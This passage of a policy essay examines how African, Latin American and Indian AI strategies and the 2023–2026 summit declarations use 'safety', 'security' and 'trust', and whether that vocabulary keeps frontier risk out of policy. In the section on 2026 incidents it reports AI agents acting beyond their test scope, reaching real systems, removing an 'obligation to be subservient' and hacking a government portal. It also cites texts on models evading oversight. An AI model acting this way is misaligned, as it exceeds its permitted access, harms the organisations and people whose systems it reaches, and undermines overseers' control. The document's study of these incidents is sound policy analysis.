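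The bill gives mixed support to acting before harm occurs. FIEMG points to its language on systemic risks from intended or unintended uses and on unforeseen effects, which is closer to frontier-safety reasoning than anything in India's action plan. But Gomes advertised the final text as "more ex post and much less ex ante", and as a step away from Europe's precautionary approach. His treatment of the preliminary assessment, in which a company works out its system's risk grade before launch, is typical. He refused to delete it because it was so important for classifying risk, but he made it good practice instead of an obligation, except for developers of general-purpose systems, who would still have to do one.

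Earlier versions of the bill listed large-scale deployment among the criteria for high risk. Gomes removed it, explaining that most AI systems learn from large volumes of data and would face too heavy a burden. This looks like a plain mistake, because it confuses the amount of data a system learns from with the number of people it can hurt. The deletions he announced did not include irreversible or hard-to-reverse harm, a criterion in the bill since 2023, so Brazil gives at least some weight to whether harm is permanent.

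The bill does not name loss of control, and it covers a model's own behaviour only where that behaviour affects rights. But Gomes was more sceptical than India's committee about human supervision, the usual remedy. He rejected an amendment that would have taken court software off the high-risk list if a person supervised it, because human operators may trust the output too much to question it. Anyone arguing that a human in the loop is an inadequate answer to loss of control could quote him.

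### Chile, Colombia and the Santiago Declaration

Chile's government introduced an AI bill in May 2024. The bill's principles are the seven requirements of the EU's expert group, lightly reworded, plus an eighth, the protection of consumers' rights. Safety shares a heading with robustness, as it does in the EU's list. The new personal data protection agency would enforce the law, so data protection specialists would decide what *seguridad* requires of an AI system. They may do this well, but their training and caseload will push them towards reading the word as security rather than safety.

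Colombia has a policy instead of a bill. CONPES 4144, approved in February 2025, commits ministries to 106 actions by 2030, and risk mitigation is one of its six lines of work, but it creates no duties for developers. Enforceable rules come from the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which is both the consumer protection agency and the data protection authority. In August 2024 it issued a circular on personal data in AI systems. Where the potential harm is uncertain but could be serious and irreversible, the circular requires companies either to refrain from processing the data or to take precautions.

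Frontier-safety arguments rest mainly on uncertainty, severity and irreversibility, and here a regulator had combined all three in a binding instruction about databases. The rule protects the people whose data a company processes, so it would not apply to a dangerous model trained on lawful data. But it shows that legal traditions built on privacy can accommodate precaution.

The Santiago Declaration of October 2023 is broader and weaker than any of these. Ministers from across the region took UNESCO's Recommendation as their starting point, asked for AI that reflects Latin American cultures and languages, and set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental council. *Seguridad* is one of several principles taken from the Recommendation. Just over a week later Chile, which had hosted the meeting, signed the Bletchley Park declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier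 AI, so Chilean diplomats were evidently willing to use "safe AI" in both senses.

### "Responsible" and "safe" in the Igarapé primer

*Responsible and Safe AI* (Neaher, Laforge and colleagues, 2024) is a primer for policymakers across the Global South from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. It defines responsible AI as AI that serves the public benefit and has built-in safeguards against harm to society, but it does not define "safe". It uses the word beside "ethical" or "equitable", as though the terms were interchangeable, and leaves it out of the five qualities it recommends for responsible design (fair, participatory, representative, interpretable and accountable).

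Frontier risk does appear, as the last of seven kinds of risk. It is called "misalignment", in which systems "go rogue" and act outside their creators' intentions. Neaher and colleagues call such risks "largely hypothetical" and report the complaint that they distract from present problems. That summary was defensible in April 2024, but it needs rewriting after the break-in at Hugging Face.

The table of possible policies further on matters more to a busy official. It has rows for bias, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity, but none for misalignment. The national security row, however, includes requiring developers to share safety and test results with the government, setting safety standards before deployment, and prohibiting the use of AI to develop dangerous biological materials. These are frontier-safety duties, and they are stronger than anything in Brazil's bill. An official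 who looked for them under "safe" or "responsible" could miss them, because they are listed under "security".

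## How summit declarations moved from safety to security and trust, 2023 to 2026

Diplomats drafting a summit declaration need words that every signatory will accept, whereas a think tank can list frontier risk under any heading it likes. Some terms are more likely than others to remain in a declaration after negotiation.

One delegation may take "safety" to mean tests for dangerous capabilities, while another takes it to mean protecting children online. If the host insists on a definition, one of them may not sign. Without one, both can sign, and each can tell its parliament that the world has adopted its priority. Drafters therefore tend to drop definitions and thresholds, which give someone something to object to, and keep broad adjectives. "Trustworthy" is particularly useful because an EU official may associate it with the seven requirements of 2019, and an American exporter with products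 that foreign governments should buy.

A vague word can no longer win broad agreement once people associate it with one side of a dispute. In 2023 a wide range of governments could endorse "AI safety". At the Paris summit in 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance spoke of "hand-wringing about safety", a remark that Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) cites in its account of the next summit. After that, a delegation that proposed the word could expect an argument about regulation, even if it meant only reliable hospital software.

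### Catastrophic harm at Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic phrase for loss of control. They said developers of frontier AI had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that agreed.

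The declaration also leaves room for the ordinary meanings of "safety". One paragraph lists safety alongside regulation, human oversight, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy. Another allows countries to classify risks according to "national circumstances". A government that cared only about data protection could sign in good conscience and quote those paragraphs at home. The declaration barely covers the security of AI systems. Apart from "cybersecurity", the word "security" appears only in "food security".

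The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced a leaders' declaration and a longer statement by ministers, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ten countries, none of them from Africa or Latin America, signed the leaders' declaration, as did the EU. The declaration calls for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase the UN General Assembly had adopted two months earlier, and names no catastrophic or severe risk.

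Ministers from 27 countries, with an EU representative, went much further. They recognised that a model could pose "severe risks" by helping someone make chemical or biological weapons, or through its "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. Governments would promote credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries.

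The ministers' statement addresses all four questions about frontier risk at least in part, although it is not binding and does not mention irreversible harm. It names dangerous capabilities and behaviour, supports "proactive measures", treats severity as important and gives developers a particular responsibility. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda joined it. India therefore agreed to language about models that evade oversight eighteen months before its domestic guidelines treated loss of control mostly as a matter of human review and circuit breakers.

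The ministers' text had more than twice as many signatories as the leaders' text and was far more specific, so declarations do not necessarily get weaker as more governments sign. Ministers responsible for technology may have had more room for detail than heads of government.

In Seoul, companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

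Six weeks later, ministers of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental group, met in New Delhi. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they repeated "safe, secure and trustworthy" and acknowledged risks from AI systems, "particularly advanced AI systems", including risks "related to safety and security and potential malicious uses". They did not explain what might go wrong with an advanced system, and the same sentence also lists disinformation, discrimination, intellectual property, personal data, children's wellbeing and the future of work. The list is broad enough to include frontier risk, along with almost any other concern. Still, ministers in New Delhi were willing to use the words "safety" and "risk" in 2024.

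### Paris drops the thresholds

India and France co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025. In their statement, reproduced by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the participants again promised "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. But the statement doesn't include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then, and it doesn't mention catastrophic harm, severe risk or frontier AI. The only risks the participants named were those to "information integrity".

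One sentence makes the benefits of AI depend on advancing "Trust and Safety". Technology companies use that phrase for the departments that deal with abusive posts, fraud and harassment. The drafters may not have intended the association, but it fits the paragraph, where the only specific risk is about information.

Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the declaration. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, Business Standard (2025) reported. Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier.

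### What the New Delhi declaration contains

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series held in the Global South. Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers access to AI, economic growth, science, skills, social empowerment and energy efficiency. One short section is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", whereas India's national AI programme calls its own pillar on the subject "Safe and Trusted AI".

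The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. "Safety" appeared twelve times in the body of the Bletchley text and four times in the Paris statement.

| Text | Signatories | Worst harm named | Main wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | AI that is "safe", "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" |
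| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | None | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | "Severe risks" from weapons and evasion of oversight | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| GPAI, New Delhi, July 2024 | Ministers of the partnership | Unspecified risks from advanced AI | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Risks to "information integrity" | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" |
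| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" |

The 2026 declaration's section on secure and trusted AI loosely resembles a passage in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, perhaps unintentionally, but makes a weaker commitment. In 2023 governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence refers to "security aspects" instead of risks, omits the actions, and calls the work "important" rather than "especially urgent".

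"Security in AI systems" most naturally means protecting those systems from attackers, as in the African Union's definition of safe AI. That reading leaves out the same dangers.

The signatories recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognised the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that countries can adapt. The Commons could include a benchmark for dangerous capabilities, but the declaration does not require anyone to write or use one.

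The New Delhi declaration leaves out most everyday concerns about AI as well as frontier risk, and focuses on access to technology instead. It does not mention privacy, bias, discrimination, consumer protection or human rights. Of the four ordinary meanings of safe AI, only reliability has a clear equivalent, in the word "robust". This goes beyond absorption, because the declaration also drops the word "safe" and most of what data-protection officials and consumer lawyers understand by it.

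### Who wanted the change

The declaration's wording was almost final by 10 February, nine days before the summit date it gives. A draft from that day, labelled "revised", is among the papers in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its section on secure and trusted AI is identical to the final one, and the rest differs only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and the list of endorsers. The declaration was widely expected on a Friday but came out late on Saturday, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The delay did not change the substance of the text.

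The draft does not record who proposed or opposed particular words, so any answer about who shaped the wording has to rest on circumstantial evidence. The United States is an obvious candidate. It had not signed the Paris statement, and its vice president had mocked the preoccupation with safety, but it signed in New Delhi. Brookings links its signature to the repeated references to voluntary and non-binding arrangements. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a declaration of about two pages. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, so a text without obligations was probably the most it would accept.

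India also had its own reasons to prefer this text. It wanted investment and wide adoption of AI, and a long list of signatures brings prestige to a summit's host. But it still used the word "safety" at home, where the official guidelines call for an AI Safety Institute. India may have given up the word in the declaration to gain signatures, or it may have considered "secure" close enough, and the guidelines are equally consistent with both explanations.

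The signatures are weak evidence of what governments believe. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda signed the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration, and it is unlikely that all five changed their minds about catastrophic risk each time. A signature mainly shows that a government could accept the text, which it can do even if the text omits its concerns.

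The list of endorsers grew after the summit. Nolan counted 88, the official copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) from the Embassy of India in Belgrade lists 89, and the ministry's list has 92. The ministry's list adds Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala to the embassy's, and these countries could join without renegotiating the text.

### Britain and the United States changed the names first

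Rich countries share responsibility for the loss of the word "safety", even though it happened at the first summit held in the Global South. The treatment of risk narrowed as the summit agenda broadened, and much of that narrowing happened in rich countries. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, 2026) describes an agenda that began with existential risk at Bletchley, was "progressively broadened" in Seoul and Paris, and centred on "real-world impact" by New Delhi.

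Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit was announced. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names did not necessarily change the institutes' work. The American centre still convenes the international network of safety institutes, according to Brookings. But a government in Africa or Latin America looking for a model in early 2026 would have found that two of the main promoters of the term "safety" no longer used it for their own institutions.

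Brookings reads the New Delhi summit more favourably. Under the heading "AI safety abides", it argues that safety persists as a practical problem of testing and standards. It cites discussions at the summit, the report by Bengio and colleagues, and work on a second version of the OECD's reporting framework for AI companies. It also notes that US guidance to federal agencies still prioritises AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient".

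This is good evidence that people continued to work on safety, but weaker evidence about the declaration, because almost all of it comes from other sources. Brookings quotes the declaration's sentence on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI as a sign that safety still mattered, but readers have to infer the idea of safety from that sentence. An official who read only the declaration would not learn that an international report on AI safety existed.

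Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, was less satisfied. He told Nolan that people at the summit were more worried than before about child safety, national security and loss of control, but that they raised these risks only in informal conversations and the official outcome left them out. The text mentions neither child safety, an ordinary safety concern, nor loss of control, a frontier risk.

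### "Frontier" without frontier risk

The summit's other result was two voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to Nolan, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also agreed to strengthen testing in languages and cultural settings that developers tend to neglect, especially in the Global South.

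In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, "frontier" describes the companies. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw's announcement that "leading frontier AI companies" had joined Indian firms such as Sarvam in a vision of "inclusive and responsible AI". The Seoul commitments, which have almost the same name but with "Safety" in place of "Impact", used "frontier" to mean where dangerous capabilities might appear. Someone who compared only the titles could easily think that New Delhi had renewed the Seoul promises.

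The language commitment is more useful for frontier safety than its wording suggests. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a refusal that works in English may fail in a language the developer hardly tested. The promised tests could find such gaps if they included requests for help with weapons. The Seoul ministers had already asked for safety tests that took linguistic and cultural diversity into account. The New Delhi commitment kept the concern for diversity but changed the aim to reliability and access for people outside English-speaking markets, who benefit even if the tests leave out weapons.

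The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about loss of control, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Those agreements would have to cover quite different subjects as well as carry legal force, since neither commitment limits what a company may build or release.

### The UN brings "safe" back

In July 2026, five months after the New Delhi summit, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. On the eve of the meeting, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026), a UN News article carried by Global Issues, asked whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. The UN brought back the earlier phrase "safe, secure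 and trustworthy AI" in one of the official themes and paired it with making different countries' rules compatible.

The formula could still be read in several ways. UN Secretary-General António Guterres named safety as one of four priorities, alongside human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). He then asked for any future agreement to put safety first, "especially the safety of children", whom he wanted to protect from manipulation and abuse (Xinhua, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026). Few governments would object to this request, and it does not commit them to any position on loss of control.

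The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members do not need governments to approve each word, addressed frontier risk more clearly than the summit declarations did. On 21 September 2026 it published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The panel reported that all three conditions for loss of control had been present together in a real system. It did not predict a severe case, but suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

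Two days later, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio named loss of control there as a major threat, along with catastrophic misuse and concentration of power. "Security" is therefore not always the narrower word. In New Delhi it meant the security of AI systems, but in New York it meant the security of countries and people, which an AI system can threaten without being hacked.

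At the same meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that countries start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This is another way to get many signatures, but governments know what they have accepted because they agree to a specific prohibition instead of a broad adjective.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI had led the Dialogue's theme on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they asked for new systems to be independently tested against agreed capability thresholds before release. They also wanted a common baseline for safety, grounded in human rights law and built from texts including the Seoul commitments and UNESCO's Recommendation. Bogantes Zamora, whose country had signed the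 New Delhi declaration, was thus asking for the kind of thresholds that had disappeared in Paris. She and Finlay also complained that scientists and diplomats were working separately, with no structured way to talk to each other.

On the diplomats' track, even human rights divided the participants. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of them in the statements by Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly. Participants did not split simply along North-South lines, and their disagreement helps explain why access to technology was an easier subject. In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation observes that inclusiveness gives such a process legitimacy but also makes it harder to agree on substance.

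The Dialogue ended without a declaration for governments to sign. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary on 8 September that identified four areas of emerging agreement. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page by the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists them as AI's promise for development weighed against its risks, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, human rights ("in particular protecting children from AI-related harms"), and international cooperation. The words "risks" and "harms" reappear, but none of the four areas contains the word "safe" or mentions frontier AI.

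## Whether the vocabulary keeps frontier risk out, or something else does

If the same governments can endorse a warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley and a text without the word "safety" in New Delhi, something other than vocabulary may be keeping frontier risk out of national policy. Still, the case that vocabulary keeps it out is stronger than it first looks.

### The exclusion claim

If the vocabulary keeps frontier risk out, it does so through an honest mistake. Suppose a minister asks whether the national AI strategy covers safety. A civil servant finds a section with that heading, sees requirements on data breaches and biased output, and says yes. Nobody has considered frontier risk and rejected it, so its advocates have no objections to rebut.

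Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger that fits this case. A manifest concept is the one people believe they are applying, and an operative concept is the one that determines how they use the word. The civil servant would probably explain "safe AI" as AI that does not hurt people, which would cover an AI-assisted epidemic. But in practice "safe" means whatever the checklist tests for. An advocate who complains that the strategy neglects safety will sound wrong to anyone who has seen the heading.

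Even if the civil servant notices the gap, the rules still apply to particular uses of AI and to deployers, because regulating these addresses safety in its everyday senses. If the worry is that a hospital's software leaks records or misses tumours, the hospital and its supplier are the right people to regulate. The company that trained the underlying model may be overseas and have no direct contract with the hospital, but a duty to test for dangerous capabilities has to bind that company before anyone uses the model. India's preference for regulating uses and Brazil's exemption for research and testing both make such a duty hard to impose.

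An official who gets past that obstacle has to compete for attention and money, and governments tend to prioritize harms already on record. This looks like the fairest part of the process, but it also works against frontier-safety arguments more than any other part.

### Ranking harms by the record

Some invented figures show why. Harm A might be faulty benefits software, which does damage every year. Harm B is a rare catastrophe.

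| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in any one year | Certain | 0.1% |
| Loss when it happens | 10,000 units | 100 million units |
| Expected loss per year | 10,000 units | 100,000 units |
| Most likely record after ten years | 100,000 units lost | No cases |

Harm B has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any given year, so the chance that ten years pass without a case is about 99% (0.999^10). Officials would need almost 700 years of records for an even chance of seeing one case, and that case would do as much damage as 10,000 years of harm A. Pooling records with neighbouring countries would not help if harm B is a worldwide event, because their records cover the same ten years. A government that ranks harms by recorded losses would put harm A at the top and leave out harm B, even though harm B does ten times as much damage on average.

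In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to that editorial, defends an old rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The conclusion depends on the 0.1%, which is made up. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, call this kind of arithmetic false precision, because a probability of AI catastrophe comes from asking experts for their opinions, not from repeated trials such as coin tosses. They also object to multiplying a small probability by a practically infinite number of future people, which the example does not do, but the rest of their criticism applies. Harm B is worse than harm A only if its yearly chance is above one in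 10,000. Ten years without a case are almost as likely if that chance is one in 1,000 (99.0%) as if it is one in 100,000 (99.99%), so the record cannot settle which harm is worse. The example shows only that an empty record is very weak evidence against a rare harm.

A government should also ask what its money can change. If a budget would cut harm A by a fifth, it would save 2,000 units a year. To match that against harm B, it would have to lower the yearly chance from 0.1% to 0.098%. A ministry with no influence over any frontier developer may be unable to achieve even that small reduction. Loi and colleagues add that the two kinds of harm may be connected, because human rights violations can weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may be unable to cooperate with others against a catastrophe. Work on harm A might therefore reduce harm B as well.

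### What the incidents of 2026 change

A record can also contain small accidents of the kind that might precede a large one. In 2026 several of these became public.

Anthropic reported in July that its Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from September, added a fourth incident from January, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

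The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

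OpenAI began publishing cases under a new disclosure framework in September. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covers the first six, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI published four more in October and rated two of them "critical".

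The case most relevant to countries that import their AI happened in Australia. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent hacked the government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed both public and non-public files. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called "fundamentally unacceptable".

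These cases weaken the exclusion claim. A government that wants real-world evidence before it regulates now has some evidence of models acting outside their instructions on other people's computers, so an official who leaves this category blank in a risk register is ignoring that evidence.

How much the evidence should count depends on what the official is measuring. The known damage was small compared with the damage a catastrophe would do, so all these cases would probably rank below ordinary deepfake fraud in a database that adds up losses. Aviation authorities, by contrast, study near misses because a near miss can have the same causes as a crash. Under a rule that requires "evidence of harm", these incidents could count for much only if evidence of danger were also accepted.

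Officials can also argue about the frequency, citing 9 runs out of 43 to support action or 4 incidents in 481 million transcripts to oppose it. Neither figure gives the rate in ordinary use, because the 43 runs were hacking exercises with safeguards off and the 481 million transcripts included many tests unrelated to hacking. The incidents also provide no evidence about biological weapons, so a government that waits for recorded harm would still have nothing to act on there.

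Much of the evidence arrived late, and most of it came from the developers. OpenAI did not discover or disclose its two "critical" cases until months after they happened, and Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra too. Anthropic agreed to give METR, which evaluates frontier models, wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. Few governments have such access, so a national database of AI incidents would mostly depend on what foreign companies chose to publish.

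Vocabulary affects how officials record an incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes an incident to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task). An official whose form has a box for cybersecurity but none for alignment will record only the security failure. The response will then be to improve network defences, without investigating why the model acted as it did.

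Relying on recorded harm also fails many people whom AI is hurting now. At a round table in New Delhi in February 2026, Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist who works with the UN, said that AI incident databases cover Africa badly. According to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), she had found that a search for "Africa" led to entries about African Americans. She also described automated grading systems that had harmed students at African universities. Because present harm can go unrecorded, a government that waits for records can neglect both its own students and a future catastrophe.

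### Other explanations

Even if the exclusion claim describes a real mechanism, something else could explain why frontier risk gets so little space.

Frontier risk may get little attention in Global South policy because most of these countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024), in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, observe that others often treat these countries as a market of consumers, and that many describe themselves that way. They add that a government may hesitate to impose protective rules on a large technology company if it needs the company's investment. Countries that do have developers give some support to the idea that having one matters. China has companies near the frontier, and an official Chinese journal has warned about human survival. In the United Arab Emirates, the AI company G42 published a frontier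 safety framework in February 2025 (Okolo 2025, *A new writing series*). But Costa Rica's technology minister has asked for capability thresholds even though the country has no frontier developer.

A shortage of people who can test models better explains why policies impose no duties on frontier risk than why they don't mention it. A ministry can mention loss of control without having a laboratory, but it cannot enforce a limit it has no means of checking. According to Okolo, African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of publications at AI conferences. If this explanation is right, policy texts should name advanced risks without attaching any mechanism to them, much as the African Union did when it listed existential risk among diplomatic topics.

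Britain offers a rough test of whether the word "safety" matters more than having an institute that can test AI systems. It took "safety" out of its institute's name in 2025, and in 2026 the institute's testers still found Mythos 5 acting outside the limits of its task. The test is imperfect because the institute had begun its work under the old name. If the African Union had required that AI systems "must not cause catastrophic harm" but had changed nothing else, it would still have nobody to test for that and no authority over a company in California.

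Urgent development needs are the most familiar explanation. Okolo told the New Delhi round table that hospitals, teachers' pay and reliable electricity would solve many problems better than AI would, and an audience member pointed out that 64% of Africans lack internet access. These needs explain why AI risk in general gets little money, but they explain less well why governments, when they do write about risk, cover privacy and bias and leave out dangerous capabilities.

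Some people have considered the frontier-safety argument and rejected its priorities. In the webinar transcribed in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a researcher of Māori descent, said the AI safety movement had failed because it chased "undefined futures" and ignored present harms. His examples were the water and power that data centres take from Pacific communities already facing rising seas. Kenya's special envoy on technology took a milder position in New Delhi. He accepted that some scientists should study rogue AI but argued that the real existential threats Africa faces are to democracy, social harmony and human agency.

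These are serious answers, and better vocabulary would not change them. But governments rarely give such answers in their strategies. If the African Union had considered loss of control and decided against covering it, its strategy would probably include at least a sentence explaining why, and it has none. India's drafters did explain why they wanted evidence first, so India is more likely than the African Union to have considered the risk and decided against covering it.

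The vocabulary seems to matter most before anyone notices that a policy leaves out frontier risk, because a section headed "safety" gives officials no reason to check. Once someone notices, the lack of testers and of authority over foreign developers probably matters more.

### A study of African priorities

The most systematic evidence comes from Iluobe and Selvan's *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (July 2026). They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements issued by ten African states and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with strategies and policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the Union. They scored each document by hand because the collection was too small and too mixed for automated text analysis. The scores for strategies cover tone, emphasis on development, safety, and how much detail the text gives about institutions and enforcement.

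Iluobe and Selvan distinguish two kinds of safety. "Proximate" safety concerns near-term risks such as disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. "Structural" safety concerns the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight, and advanced AI that pursues goals at odds with human welfare, the only one of these risks that is close to loss of control.

All fourteen strategies scored "high" on development. Their safety scores varied widely, and six strategies scored "low": those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia. The table gives the safety scores of the nine countries and the African Union for which the study scored both strategies and speeches.

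| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |

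The strategy scored higher than the speeches in four cases, and the speeches scored higher only in South Africa. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to include aspirations a government can't carry out, which would explain the pattern.

Where governments did discuss safety, they wrote overwhelmingly about proximate risks. Iluobe and Selvan suggest this is because disinformation and privacy violations fit existing rules, have identifiable victims, and create political pressure at home. They reject the idea that safety is a luxury to postpone until a country is richer, since disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already happening. They conclude that existing policies seem to give structural risks no attention at all. This overstates their findings, because they also report that Kenya's strategy treats the power of technology platforms as a governance challenge.

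Iluobe and Selvan's main exception is Morocco, which they write has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI, both in its policy framework and in public statements. Its speeches were also the only ones to score below "high" on development. This could mean that a government less absorbed in catching up can focus more on risk, though Nigeria's strategy scored "high" on both development and risk, so the two can go together. Iluobe and Selvan quote nothing from the Moroccan texts, so it is unclear whether "advanced AI" there means frontier models or just recent ones.

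The study cannot separate the effect of vocabulary from the effect of priorities. Its safety score measures the prominence of "ethical, governance, and risk-management concerns", so a strategy can score well without mentioning anything a frontier-safety researcher would recognise. The African Union scored "medium-high" even though its definition of safety is about keeping intruders out. Absorption would therefore raise a country's score when it should lower it. Iluobe and Selvan also do not report checking whether a second reader would have given the same scores.

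The results count somewhat against development needs as an explanation for the differences between countries. Emphasis on development was "high" in every strategy, so it cannot explain why safety scores range from low to high, although a finer scale might have shown a connection. Language is another possible explanation, since five of the six low-scoring strategies come from countries whose official language is French or Arabic. But that could reflect the wording of the texts, the difficulty of scoring them, or chance, and Morocco is an exception.

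An experiment could better separate the effect of vocabulary from other causes. Researchers could show officials the same duty, such as testing before release whether a model could help someone misuse pathogens, and label it "safety" for some, "security" for others and "reliability" for the rest. If acceptance varied with the label, vocabulary would be at least partly responsible. If officials in all three groups said they had nobody to run the test, lack of capacity would be the better explanation.

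### Whose meaning came first

Critics can object to the word "absorption" because it implies that "safe AI" first referred to frontier risk and that governments then replaced this meaning with their own. They can argue that the governments' meaning came first.

Engineers used "safety" long before anyone applied it to AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that definitions common in AI do not capture the word's broader engineering meaning and may directly contradict it. On this view, a system that does what its designers intend still needs a separate safety assessment, because good intentions do not prevent accidents. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, proposes defining safety broadly as the absence of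 harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes.

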